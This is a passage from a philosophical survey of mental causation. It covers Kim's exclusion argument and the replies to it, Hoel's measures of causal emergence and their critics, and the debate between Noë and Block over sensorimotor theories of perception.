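A defender of exclusion could argue in reverse that, because cancer does cause death, there must be a bottom level. But physicists find out what matter consists of by experiment, and it would be very strange if a principle about causes could settle the question.

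Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, sides with Kim. Block had said that there are causal laws at many levels and that they do not compete. Holubenko replies that there is one reality, with its causal laws, and that the levels are only different ways of describing it. If so, neuroscience is also only one way of describing that reality, which gives no reason to credit the neural state with causal power and deny it to the pain.

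### Kim's reply and whether it works

Block had raised the worry briefly in 1990, and Kim gave a two-part answer in his 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*. He first distinguished levels from orders. On his account, a property's level depends on what kind of thing has it, so the properties of people, cells and molecules are on three different levels. A supervening property and its base belong to the same thing. For example, Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, and all three are properties of Socrates. Likewise, pain and N are both properties of the woman, so they differ in order but not in level. Even if N excludes the pain, then, no causal power passes from the woman to her molecules.

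This protects people and other large objects, but not their properties. The woman also has biochemical and atomic properties, such as having atoms arranged in a certain way. If exclusion applies between properties of one thing, her neural properties exclude her pain as a cause, and her biochemical and atomic properties exclude her neural ones. Kim admitted that exclusion within a level was still a problem.

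The second part of Kim's answer relies on what he called micro-based properties. A thing has such a property if it divides completely into non-overlapping parts a₁, …, aₙ, where a₁ has the property P₁, a₂ has P₂ and so on, and the parts stand in a relation R to one another. Being water, for instance, is being made of hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded in a certain way. Micro-based properties can have causal powers that none of the parts has, as when a brick breaks a window that none of its atoms could break. Kim also identified each micro-based property with the corresponding arrangement of parts. If being water is the same property as consisting of H₂O, neither can exclude the other as a cause. So if the woman's neural properties are identical with biochemical arrangements, and these with atomic ones, her neural properties keep their causal powers. Mental properties that are not identical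 with any such arrangement still lose their causal powers.

*Kim's toppling house of cards* describes Noordhof's objection that the parts and their relations would pre-empt the micro-based property just as N pre-empts the pain. The objection fails if the identities hold, because a property cannot pre-empt itself.

Block objected to Kim that many properties in causal laws have more than one composition. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both are rigid, and the conservation of angular momentum applies to both in the same way as long as they remain rigid. Since rigidity cannot be identical with two different atomic arrangements, Kim had to split it into diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity, much as he had split jade and pain in 1992. He would have to split temperature too, since its bases also vary. Kim's reason for splitting properties was that their realisers obey different laws. Block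 replied that physicists also have a law that covers all rigid bodies, and he saw no reason why the more detailed laws should invalidate it.

Kim's 2005 book suggests another way to stop the drainage, by observing that biology is not causally closed, since radiation, which is not biological, makes cells mutate. If biochemistry is not closed either, one cannot use closure to argue that a neural state's biochemical base excludes the neural state. But Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that one of Kim's two versions of the argument does not need closure. It relies on the principle that whatever a state causes, its base causes too, and this applies at every level. The other version uses closure, but the excluding cause can come from anywhere in the physical domain. That cause excludes the neural state just as it excludes the pain, unless the neural state is identical with some physical arrangement.

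Kim replied to Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, with a slightly reformulated version of the argument. His position still depends on identities. If human neural properties are identical with lower-level arrangements despite small variations between brains, it is hard to see why human thoughts should not be identical with neural properties despite similar variations. Kim accepted this for thoughts. He treated conscious pain differently only because its feel resists definition by causal role, a reason unrelated to levels.

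### Neural codes are higher-level too

The drainage problem also arises for anyone who attributes all of a mental state's effects to its informational constituents. In the case of the drawer, these might include a neural code for where the damage is and the motor commands that tighten the face. But a neural code is itself a higher-level kind, since different chemicals could realise the same code, as they do lateral inhibition in horseshoe crabs and mammals. If the pain doesn't cause the wince because the codes are enough to produce it, then the codes don't cause it either, because the movements of ions and transmitter molecules are enough.

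Block described a brain that is the mirror image of a normal one. The two would obey the same neurological laws and presumably use the same codes, but their molecules would have opposite handedness, so a drug that affects one might not affect the other. The codes have effects that do not depend on the handedness of the molecules. If this is a reason to treat the codes as causes, there is a similar reason to treat pains as causes, because pains have effects that do not depend on one particular code.

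Codes also face a difficulty of their own, because the information they carry may play no part in their effects. Dretske pointed out that a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not to its having come from the United States Mint, which is part of what makes it a quarter. Likewise, a pattern of nerve impulses affects the next cell through its timing and strength. Whether it carries information about the finger depends on how such patterns have come about, and this seems to make no difference to the next cell. Someone defending the codes' causal role might identify each code with a particular electrochemical pattern, but someone else could then identify each pain with a particular set of codes.

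### Two ways of being distinct

Sydney Shoemaker and Derk Pereboom both keep pain distinct from its realiser and reject exclusion, but they mean different things by "distinct".

Shoemaker's subset view, published in 2001, starts from the idea that what a property is depends on the causal powers it gives to things that have it. N gives the woman the power to flinch from what hurts her and to want the pain to stop. It also gives her other powers, such as the power to produce a particular reading on an electrode. Pain gives her only the first group. When an octopus is in pain, its own neural state gives it all the powers that pain confers, along with others that no human has. A state realises pain if its powers include all of pain's powers. So pain is distinct from N as a part is distinct from a whole, and both have the very same power to make her flinch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy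 compares this to a man treading on a woman's toe, where he and his foot both hurt her without competing as causes.

This explains why exclusion fails for pain and N, and it works even if matter has no bottom level, since states at different levels would share powers rather than take them from one another. The blog post *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties* also argues that the view fits how scientists explain things at several levels better than identity does. A commenter on the post wondered whether the underlying physical interactions would still do all the causing. Shoemaker could accept this, because on his view the pain's causing the wince is part of what those interactions amount to. But the pain then has no power that N lacks. The view also has a technical problem, because being in pain while standing in Paris confers all of pain's powers and some others, but it would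 be odd to say that it realises pain. And if the feel of a pain is something more than its causal powers, as Kim believed, the view does not cover it.

Pereboom argued in 2002 that even a single pain is distinct from the physical state that realises it. He compared the pain to a ship, which is not identical with its present planks because the same ship could have had a few different ones. Similarly, the woman could have had this very pain if a few different nerve cells had fired instead. He also held that N's powers constitute the pain's power to cause the wince, as the planks constitute the ship, but that the pain's power is not identical with any power of N. Kim had recognised that identical causes do not compete, and Pereboom claimed that the same is true when one cause constitutes the other.

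On this view the pain's power is its own in a stricter sense than on Shoemaker's. But Pereboom has to explain why constitution removes competition, and critics including Alyssa Ney and John Heil have doubted that it does. His best argument is that N's powers supply everything in the pain's power. Someone who accepts exclusion will then ask why we should count a second power at all. Pereboom can point to the ship, which is a different thing from its planks but takes up no more room in the harbour than they do.

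His view would also fit the claim that some bodily movements are part of a feeling. The movements' powers would then help constitute the feeling's powers, and the feeling could still have effects as a feeling. He and Shoemaker both conclude that the pain and N each cause the wince. Neither view settles whether the pain or N better explains why the woman winced.

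## Comparing mental states and their parts as causes, from 1992

Even if the pain and its realiser N both cause the wince, one of them may account for it better. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed choosing between them by a test he called proportionality. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red and at nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it is more specific than necessary, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Its being coloured is not specific enough, since she ignores green. Its being red is as specific as it needs to be, so Yablo took the redness to be the cause.

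He thought that pain is related to N much as red is to scarlet. The woman would probably have winced in a slightly different neural state too, so N includes detail that made no difference to the wince, which the pain does not include.

The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of Yablo's claim. On the weaker version, it is better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did. On the stronger version, it is false that the scarlet colour caused it. The stronger version is hard to believe, because Sophie would not have pecked if the target had been green. Its being scarlet rather than green therefore made a difference, although its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. On the weaker version, the pain explains the wince better than N does, but N still causes the wince, so this version does not show that the pain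 does anything N does not.

The analogy with colours is also imperfect. Scarlet is one way of being red, so philosophers call red the determinable and scarlet one of its determinates. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, mental states and their realisers do not meet the conditions for this relation. One condition is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over, but it isn't obvious that a creature couldn't have two realisers of pain at once. Proportionality can do without the analogy, though, because it only requires that the pain could have had a different realiser.

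### When a mental state excludes its realiser

In 2009 the philosophers List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned proportionality into a formal test. They held that F causes G if F makes the difference to whether G occurs, which requires two things:

1. In all the closest situations in which F is present, G is present.
2. In all the closest situations in which F is absent, G is absent.

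The closest situations are those most like the actual one in the respects that matter, which for Sophie means that she has had the same training and sees a target in the same setting. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" fails condition 1, because patients who take 100 mg do not recover, and "exactly 150 mg" fails condition 2, because patients who take 200 mg do.

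List and Menzies applied the test to experiments by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which James Woodward had already discussed. The group recorded from neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains, which encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of individual firings produce the same average rates. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and one such sequence realises the intention. The intention meets both conditions for causing the reach. The sequence fails condition 2, because without it another sequence would probably have realised the same intention and the monkey would have reached anyway.

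They proved that if a mental state makes the difference to a piece of behaviour, it excludes its realiser as a cause if and only if, in at least one of the closest situations without that realiser, the creature still has the mental state and still behaves in that way. They call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. If there is no such situation, the mental state and the realiser both count as causes. In other cases only the realiser does, for example if a monkey makes some very precise movement only when its neurons fire in one particular sequence. Kim had treated exclusion as a truth about causation in general, but on this account it depends on the creature and the behaviour, and a mental state can exclude its realiser as well as be excluded by it.

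Kim replied to such accounts that exclusion concerns causation as production, in which one thing brings another about, and not mere difference-making. List and Menzies complain that nobody has said clearly what production is. Production cannot just mean guaranteeing the effect, because a man's taking contraceptive pills guarantees that he will not get pregnant but does not cause it. But Kim could have meant something more, such as the physical process that runs from the nerves to the facial muscles. The pain could make the difference to whether the woman winces without adding anything to that process.

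The test also depends heavily on which situations count as closest. If the woman never shut the drawer in any of the closest situations without N, N would pass condition 2. List and Menzies reply that people ordinarily expect a cause to keep having its effect when circumstances change a little. They borrow two examples from David Lewis. A point-blank gunshot would have killed the victim in almost any similar circumstances. Lewis also imagined writing a letter of recommendation that changed who got which job, who married whom and so who was later born. Few would say the letter caused the eventual deaths of the people born as a result, although without it they would never have been born. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim's argument relies on a slanted view of causation, but thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on whether a causal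 relation is sensitive to its realisers.

In the monkey example, the intention is a better cause of the reach than the individual firings, but no better than the neurons' average firing rate, and the general result does not remove this limit. The average rate is a neural code, one of the intention's informational constituents. It leaves out exactly the same details as the intention and also passes both conditions. The intention would be a better cause than the code only if the monkey could form the same intention with a different code and still reach for the fruit. Andersen's group also recorded the neurons without altering them, so the claim that a different sequence of firings would have led to the same reach is an inference from correlations.

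### Interventions and stable causes

Woodward's own account, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, ties causation to manipulation. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. Woodward defined an intervention on X with respect to Y by four conditions:

1. It causes a change in X.
2. It overrides whatever normally determines X.
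3. It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. It does not go together with any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

X causes Y in given circumstances if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the variables on other routes to Y stay fixed. This definition is broad enough to count both the red and the scarlet colour of the target as causes of Sophie's peck, since changing either in the right way would stop her from pecking.

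The woman's pain was a problem for the definition. The pain supervenes on N, so anything that removes the pain also changes N, and N seems to have its own route to the wince, which violates condition 3. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's account therefore supports Kim. In 2015 Woodward amended the definition so that an intervention on a state may also change the state's supervenience base. Testing whether the pain is a cause then no longer requires holding N fixed.

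This treatment is not special to mental causes, because other variables need it too. Suppose that LDL, one kind of cholesterol, makes plaque build up in the arteries, and HDL, another kind, reduces it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two, so nobody can change LDL while holding both HDL and the total fixed, but it would be absurd to conclude that LDL is harmless. Holding other variables fixed makes sense only if each variable can be set independently, a condition Woodward calls independent fixability. The pain and N do not meet it, so he concludes that asking which of them is responsible for the wince is incoherent in his framework.

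Under the amendment, every intervention that shows the pain to be a cause of the wince also changes N, so its result is what one would expect if N alone caused the wince. No such experiment could reveal an effect of the pain beyond N's effects. Experimenters who manipulate mental states to find out what they consist of face a related difficulty.

Woodward's further test, conditional irrelevance, gives more information. A higher-level state passes if, once it is fixed, the details of its realiser no longer matter to the effect. A thermometer in a jar of gas shows the same reading for a vast number of combinations of molecular energies, as long as their average is the same. Given the temperature, the particular combination is irrelevant to the reading. Total cholesterol fails the test because a high total clogs the arteries if it is mostly LDL but not if it is mostly HDL, so a doctor who knows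 only the total lacks relevant information.

If pain passes the test, someone who wants to predict or prevent the wince can ignore which realiser the woman has. This result is stronger than Yablo's because it is a fact about her body, not only about which explanation people find helpful. It makes the pain's link with the wince more stable than the link between any one realiser and the wince. The pain still has no effect that its realisers lack, because each of them would make her wince.

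### Do functional states pass these tests?

A critic can use Woodward's conditions to argue against functionalism. Independent fixability also applies to causes and their effects. The position of a wheel does not cause the position of its spoke, for instance, because nobody can set the two separately. Suppose functionalists define pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes avoidance, such as wincing and pulling away. Then nobody could produce pain without avoidance, so pain is not distinct enough from avoidance to cause it. C-fibre activity is distinct enough, since a surgeon could cut the nerves to the muscles and prevent avoidance while the activity continued.

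Functionalists can reply that they usually define pain by its *typical* causes and effects, so a drug that relaxes the muscles of the face can stop the wince without stopping the pain. The critic can answer that this definition requires pain to make avoidance likely, so nobody can produce pain without also producing that likelihood. This is true, but it shows only that the pain does not cause the woman's tendency to wince. The pain may still cause this particular wince, which was the original question.

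The second argument uses multiple realisability, which functionalists regard as one of their strengths. Any shade of red will make Sophie peck. But if a surgeon replaced the woman's pain state with its octopus counterpart, she would probably not wince, and might have a seizure. Replacing the total realiser would not help either, just as one could not fit a mouse with an elephant's whole circulatory system. So it matters a great deal how pain is realised, and pain seems to fail the test of conditional irrelevance. A functionalist might say that pain causes avoidance in general, whatever form each takes in a given species. But that leaves the woman's particular wince without a mental cause. It also makes higher-level causes too easy to find, since one could equally say that "hurricane or fire" causes "flood or smoke".

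A better reply uses Woodward's restriction to given circumstances. Red causes pecking given Sophie's training, though other pigeons ignore red. In the same way, pain causes wincing given that the woman has a human body. Slightly different states of her nervous system could realise her pain, and a difference of a few cells probably wouldn't affect whether she winces. This reply preserves her pain as a stable cause but concedes something to Kim. The stable relation holds between human pain and human winces, and he had already allowed that human pain might be a genuine kind. Putnam's octopuses are irrelevant to this relation, because the realisers that matter vary within one nervous system.

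The third argument concerns the ways a person can fail to be in pain. Suppose the total realiser includes the connections that let C-fibre activity play its role. If someone cut the connection from damaged tissue just as the woman's fibres began to fire, the total realiser would be gone, and by definition so would the pain, but the fibres would still make her wince. Other ways of removing the pain, such as silencing the fibres, would stop the wince, so whether she winces depends on how the pain is removed. Few people would agree, however, that the cut had ended her pain. Functionalists can avoid this result by defining pain as whichever state usually plays the role in human beings, since one severed connection would not change what is usual.

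### Measuring causal power in bits

In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made a bolder claim: a higher-level description of a system can be causally more informative than a complete lower-level one. They used a measure called effective information. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its n possible states equally often and observes which state comes next. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that state i leads to state j, and let qⱼ be the average of these probabilities over all the states i. Then

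EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ),

where the sums leave out transitions with zero probability. This is the average number of bits that setting the system's present state provides about its next one. An ordinary light switch scores 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, scores 8. Random behaviour lowers the score, and so do different states that lead to the same result.

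Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always leads to itself. The first three could stand for neural patterns that all realise a lasting pain, and the fourth for a pattern without pain. With each state set a quarter of the time, every qⱼ is 1/4. States 1 to 3 each contribute log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), about 0.415 bits, and state 4 contributes log₂(1/(1/4)), or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

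We can group the first three states as A and call the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we set A and B half the time each, each contributes log₂(1/(1/2)), so the average is 1 bit. This grouped description scores higher than the one that distinguishes states 1, 2 and 3. Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence.

Hoel explains this by comparison with error-correcting codes. Someone using the four states to send messages would be trying to send 2 bits at each step, but the receiver could not tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. With A and B, the sender transmits only 1 bit, but it always arrives intact. Hoel thinks that higher-level states reduce uncertainty about what causes what in the same way. Grouping can also help in systems without randomness, when several states lead to the same outcome. One such system, a network of six logic gates, scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits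 when grouped. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied the measure to protein networks in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

In the four-state example, the extra information comes from the weights, meaning how often each state is set. Setting A half the time, and choosing evenly among its members, means setting states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time. With those weights, the average probabilities qⱼ in the detailed description become 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. States 1 to 3 then each contribute log₂((1/3)/(1/6)), which is 1 bit, and state 4 contributes log₂(1/(1/2)), also 1 bit. The detailed description therefore scores 1 bit, the same as the grouped one. Equal weights on the four states amount to setting A three quarters of the time, and the grouped description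 then scores only 0.81 bits.

| How often one sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four separate states | Grouped as A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same score in each row, and causal emergence appears only if one compares the first row's detailed score with the second row's grouped score. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* and called the whole effect a matter of normalisation. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it is in, so the exact state is always at least as useful for predicting what comes next. The effect also disappears if the groups are the same size. For example, eight states that form two such closed groups of four score 1 bit under either description.

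Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replied that the two levels should have different weights. Otherwise, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". Similarly, researchers running a drug trial do not adjust the size of each group for the number of molecular states a treated patient could be in. This is a good reason to use equal weights when measuring how strongly one higher-level variable controls another, but it does not show that the detailed description leaves out causal information, since the same manipulations yield the same 1 bit in both descriptions. Hoel acknowledged that nobody had proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation.

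Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, found that the measure can also group states that behave differently. In one example, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, state 2 does so with probability 0.1, and state 3 always leads to itself. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. It still matters which of the two the system is in, so the group fails the test of conditional irrelevance, as total cholesterol does. They also showed that grouping the states and then following the system for two steps can give a different result from following it first and then grouping. Since the investigator chooses the equal weights, the measure indicates what a system could do under ideal inputs, whether or not a brain ever receives them.

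### The revised theory of 2025

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepted that the original theory should not depend on equal weights. The original theory also had the awkward consequence that the best higher-level description could exclude the lower-level one, which is Kim's argument in reverse. The new theory scores each description by adding its determinism and specificity and subtracting 1. Determinism is 1 if every state leads to one successor with certainty, and 0 if the successors are completely random. Specificity is 1 if the successors, taken over all the interventions, are spread evenly across the states, and 0 if every state leads to the same one.

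In the four-state example, with equal weights at each level, the detailed description scores 0.41. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. From these gains, Hoel attributes 0.41 of the system's causal workings to the separate states, 0.17 to the pair and 0.42 to the full group, so no level excludes another. The theory also rules out any grouping that misdescribes how the system moves from state to state, including the one in Eberhardt and Lee's example.

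The gains from grouping survive when the weights match. With weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 on the four states, the detailed description scores 0.5 and the grouped one still scores 1. Determinism plus specificity minus 1 equals the information in bits divided by log₂ n, the number of bits needed to specify one of n states. Both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the detailed one scores half as much because specifying one of four states takes 2 bits. The new score is therefore higher for a description with no idle detail. This is close to Yablo's idea of proportionality, but adds a way to measure it.

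The effect also changes along with the cause. State 1 already guarantees that the system will be in A next, but not which member of A it will be in, and the grouped description doesn't predict that either. So A leads to A more reliably than state 1 leads to any particular state. This difference in reliability between the two causal relations is real, but it doesn't show that A brings about something state 1 could not.

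In Hoel's theory, higher-level states still supervene on lower-level ones, and he does not claim that higher levels break the laws of lower ones. Causal emergence vanishes if each lower-level state leads with certainty to a single next state that no other state leads to. Hoel regards it as an open question whether fundamental physics is like this. He adds that a model of the entire universe would have no place for causes, because nothing outside it could intervene. If he is right, the amount of causal emergence depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and someone could remove it by including more of the surroundings.

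The philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes higher-level things as causally autonomous if they are "distinctively efficacious" compared with what they depend on. One way to be distinctive is to be more reliable, or insensitive to the choice of realiser. Another would be to have a power that the realiser lacks, but comparing descriptions could not establish this. The probabilities for A and B follow from those for the four separate states, just as the effects of pain follow from those of its realisers in all the tests from Yablo's onwards. Evidence of a new power would have to come from neurons that, when they realise a pain, behave differently from how one would predict from their physiology alone.

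## Is bodily skill part of perceiving? Noë and Block, from 2001

The arguments about pain assumed that its realiser is a state of the nervous system. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) questioned whether the same is true of seeing. They proposed that seeing is a way of acting, in which a person explores her surroundings, and that brain activity alone does not produce the experience.

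O'Regan and Noë started from a gap in theories of neural codes. If neuroscientists found that a certain rhythm of firing always accompanies seeing, they still would not know why, since similar rhythms occur elsewhere in nature without any experience. A code also would not explain why red looks more like pink than like black. Red and pink things have similar effects on the eye, but it does not follow that seeing them must feel similar. In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller had traced the differences between the senses to the particular nerves that carry their signals, and most scientists still accepted some version of this. O'Regan and Noë asked what about the optic nerve makes its signals feel like seeing and not like hearing.

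### The laws of seeing and touching

They compare the brain to imaginary engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has scrambled the cables, so that the lights and dials no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms. Similarly, nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the hand, but signals from the two change in different ways when the body moves.

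A sensorimotor contingency is a rule about how sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. When a person blinks, the image on her retina goes blank, but the sounds she hears stay the same. When she walks forward, the image on her retina expands. When she moves her head towards the source of a sound, it gets louder but keeps its pitch. She can see only the front of a mug at any moment, and its colour and brightness vary with the light. Her hand can enclose most of it at once, and the mug feels the same in the dark. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing differs from touching because the two follow different rules, and a person sees when she has mastered the rules for vision and is using them.

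Some of the rules concern objects. A patient who gained his sight after cataract surgery was surprised by how much a round coin changed shape when someone turned it. O'Regan and Noë suggested that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all such possible distortions. When the eye moves along a long straight line, the image on the retina stays the same, and it changes when the eye moves off the line. The same pattern would hold in the brain's input even if the optic nerve were scrambled at random, so a brain could detect straightness whatever neural code it used.

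On this account, seeing seems to be a higher-level kind, since the same rules could hold for creatures with different neural codes. The example shows how a brain could pick out straight lines without a corrected inner picture of them, but it is a further claim that a line's looking straight consists in the perceiver's grasp of the rule.

### Block's laptop

Ned Block argued in *Behaviorism Revisited*, a commentary on the 2001 paper, that experience depends on more than sensorimotor contingencies. He took the theory to imply that any two systems with the same contingencies have the same experiences. He imagined a person who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and is so paralyzed that she can do little more than blink. So few contingencies apply to her that a programmer could write them all into an ordinary laptop. On Block's reading, the theory then implies that the laptop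 has the same visual experiences she does, but he thought it obvious that she has visual experiences and the laptop has none.

Block called the theory a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. He pointed out that behaviourism is not even true of computers, because one computer may do a sum in decimal while another converts it to binary and back and gets the same result. He concluded that experience depends on what happens between input and output.

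Noë answered the charge of behaviourism with the example of someone who says "Nein!" A listener who knows German hears the word for "no", while one who knows only English may hear the number nine. They are disposed to react differently, but they hear different things because of the knowledge they bring to the sound. In his view, perceiving likewise depends on practical knowledge of how movement affects sensation, and dispositions to behave only follow from that knowledge. Noë thereby accepts that something between input and output matters, so a critic can ask whether the knowledge is anywhere but in the brain.

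Block and Noë may also have meant different things by "experience". Both discussed someone who puts half a ping-pong ball over each eye and sees only a uniform white. Block judged this experience as vivid as any other, though it contains much less information. Noë said that the person has visual impressions but is effectively blind, because she learns nothing about her surroundings from them.

### Having a skill and using it

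In his book *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë made an explicit constitutive claim. His *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006) summarised it: our ability to perceive "not only depends on, but is constituted by" sensorimotor knowledge. He contrasted this with photography, where the photographer has to carry her camera to the right place but the carrying is no part of the picture. Most people think of moving and seeing in this way, and Noë thought they were wrong.

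Noë also wrote that what we perceive depends on "what we do (or what we know how to do)", and the two halves of this phrase support different theories. If perceiving consists partly in *exercising* a bodily skill, then movements of the eyes, head and hands are part of perceiving. People can see while they keep still, but Noë pointed out that even then their eyes make tiny movements, and that an image fades if it is fixed to one place on the retina. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, replied that people see such an image at first, and that the fading shows only that eye movements causally influence seeing. Similarly, movement turns on a motion-sensitive lamp but is not part of its light.

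If perceiving requires only *having* the skill, a person can perceive while keeping still. Noë relied on this reading when he discussed paralysis. People who cannot move their limbs still understand how movement would change what they see, and most can move their eyes and head. Kenneth Aizawa later challenged him with cases of much more complete paralysis. This reading makes the claim easier to defend, but the skill could then be a state of the brain, and nothing outside the brain would have to be part of perceiving. Noë argued that only a creature with a suitable body could have such skills. A creature may need such a body to acquire them, but a violinist who loses an arm arguably still knows how to play.

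Noë's case for the importance of skill rests partly on what he called experiential blindness, in which a person receives normal stimulation but can't see normally because she does not understand it. In 1951 the psychologist Ivo Kohler reported experiments with goggles that distort the light reaching the eyes. One of his subjects, K., saw walls slant and trucks bend whenever he moved his head. The light reaching K.'s eyes was sharp and full of information, but it varied with his movements in a new way, and Noë concluded that this was why his sight broke down. When someone first puts on reversing goggles, objects on the left look as if they are on the right. As the wearer adapts, they come to sound and feel as if they are on the right too. Finally they look as if they are on the left again, though they still stimulate the parts of the brain that normally respond to things on the right.

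Prinz interpreted the reports differently. The wearers never say that they are blind, and as long as they keep still they see normally, though the wrong way round. He suggested that the visual system keeps predicting what comes next and that the goggles make these predictions wrong, which would account for the shifting and doubled images. He also doubted that the scene ever turns back the right way round. Someone who combs her hair in a mirror learns to move her hand correctly, but her reflection still appears to be in front of her. Studies of goggle wearers found the important changes in the cerebellum and parietal cortex, which help control the body, and not in the visual cortex. This supports Prinz's suggestion that it is the movements that adapt, though he admitted that the reports are unclear on this point.

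Prinz argued that even if the goggles did change how things look, this would not establish Noë's claim. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes which sound people hear, but nobody infers that hearing consists partly in seeing. Prinz thought that a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein did not establish the claim either. They raised kittens in the dark except for short periods in a lit room, where one kitten walked around and pulled another along in a cradle. Both had the same visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten later guided its paws normally and avoided steep drops. Noë thought that the carried kitten had been unable to learn how movement changed what it saw. Prinz replied that it may have seen just as well without knowing what the things it saw meant for its body. He added that nobody had replicated the study and that the carried kittens soon recovered.

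Prinz concluded that action affects perception causally but does not constitute it. His alternative explanations show that Noë's evidence is compatible with a merely causal influence, but they do not rule out constitution, since changing a constituent of perception would also change perception. His stronger evidence is that people with damage to brain areas that control movement can still see. This counts against the claim that perceiving requires an ability to move, but less clearly against the claim that it requires knowledge of what movement would do.

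### What remains when everything inessential is gone

Block made the causal-constitutive objection to Noë in a review of his book in 2005. He defined the "minimal constitutive supervenience base" of an experience as the minimal condition that is metaphysically sufficient for it. "Metaphysically" here means in any possible situation, including those that the laws of nature rule out. One can think of finding the base in three steps:

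1. Take some condition that guarantees the experience in every possible situation, such as the whole state of a woman and her kitchen while she looks at a sponge.
2. Remove whatever the condition can lose and still guarantee the experience.
3. Whatever remains is the base, and only what belongs to it constitutes the experience.

If the same signals in the optic nerve could have arisen without light from the sponge and led to the same experience, then by this test the light is only a cause. Block read Noë as claiming that the skilled, active body remains after step 2, but Block himself held that nothing outside the brain does. He accepted that people would not have the experiences they do without bodies and movement. But he thought the right brain state would be enough for those experiences, whatever caused it, and concluded that Noë had mistaken a cause of experience for a constituent. Adams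 and Aizawa later made a similar objection to theories of the extended mind in general.

Block illustrated this with a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles, in exactly the state of someone's brain during an experience. He held that things would feel the same to it, although its state would not represent the same things, since it had never had contact with them. The example clarifies his position but doesn't support it, because anyone who doubts that a brain state is enough for experience will also doubt that this brain has experiences.

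Dreams and mental images are better evidence, because they actually occur. In both, people have experiences much like those of seeing while they are hardly moving, so not every such experience requires movement. Block found it unclear that a dreamer is even poised to move. And if the view requires only that the dreamer know what movement would do, it no longer holds that the experience consists in activity. But a dreamer has a living body and years of practice at seeing, so dreams don't establish Block's own claim that the brain state would be enough without them.

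In *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), Block added that nobody had said which sensorimotor laws matter. People reach for an object almost as accurately when it is 70 degrees from where they are looking as when it is 5 degrees away, but they are about ten times worse at telling things apart by sight at 70 degrees. The laws that guide the hand therefore seem to have little to do with how the object looks. O'Regan replied that every law the brain is tuned to contributes to the experience, and that being able to grip things is part of what it is like to see them from the corner of one's eye.

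O'Regan also said that during hallucinations, vivid mental images and direct brain stimulation, brain systems become active much as they do in normal seeing, so the person has the experience of normal seeing until she moves and finds that the usual laws don't hold. This concedes a good deal to Block, because the brain's activity seems to be enough for the experience, at least until she moves. The laws then explain why that activity goes with one experience and not another.

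### Would a vat have to be a body?

The chance brain is a variant of the brain in a vat, which a scientist keeps alive and stimulates so that it has normal experiences. Thompson and Cosmelli considered what the vat would have to do. In an earlier paper, *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson 2010), they had complained that philosophers picture the brain in the vat as a machine that someone can control from outside, although the brain generates most of its activity itself.

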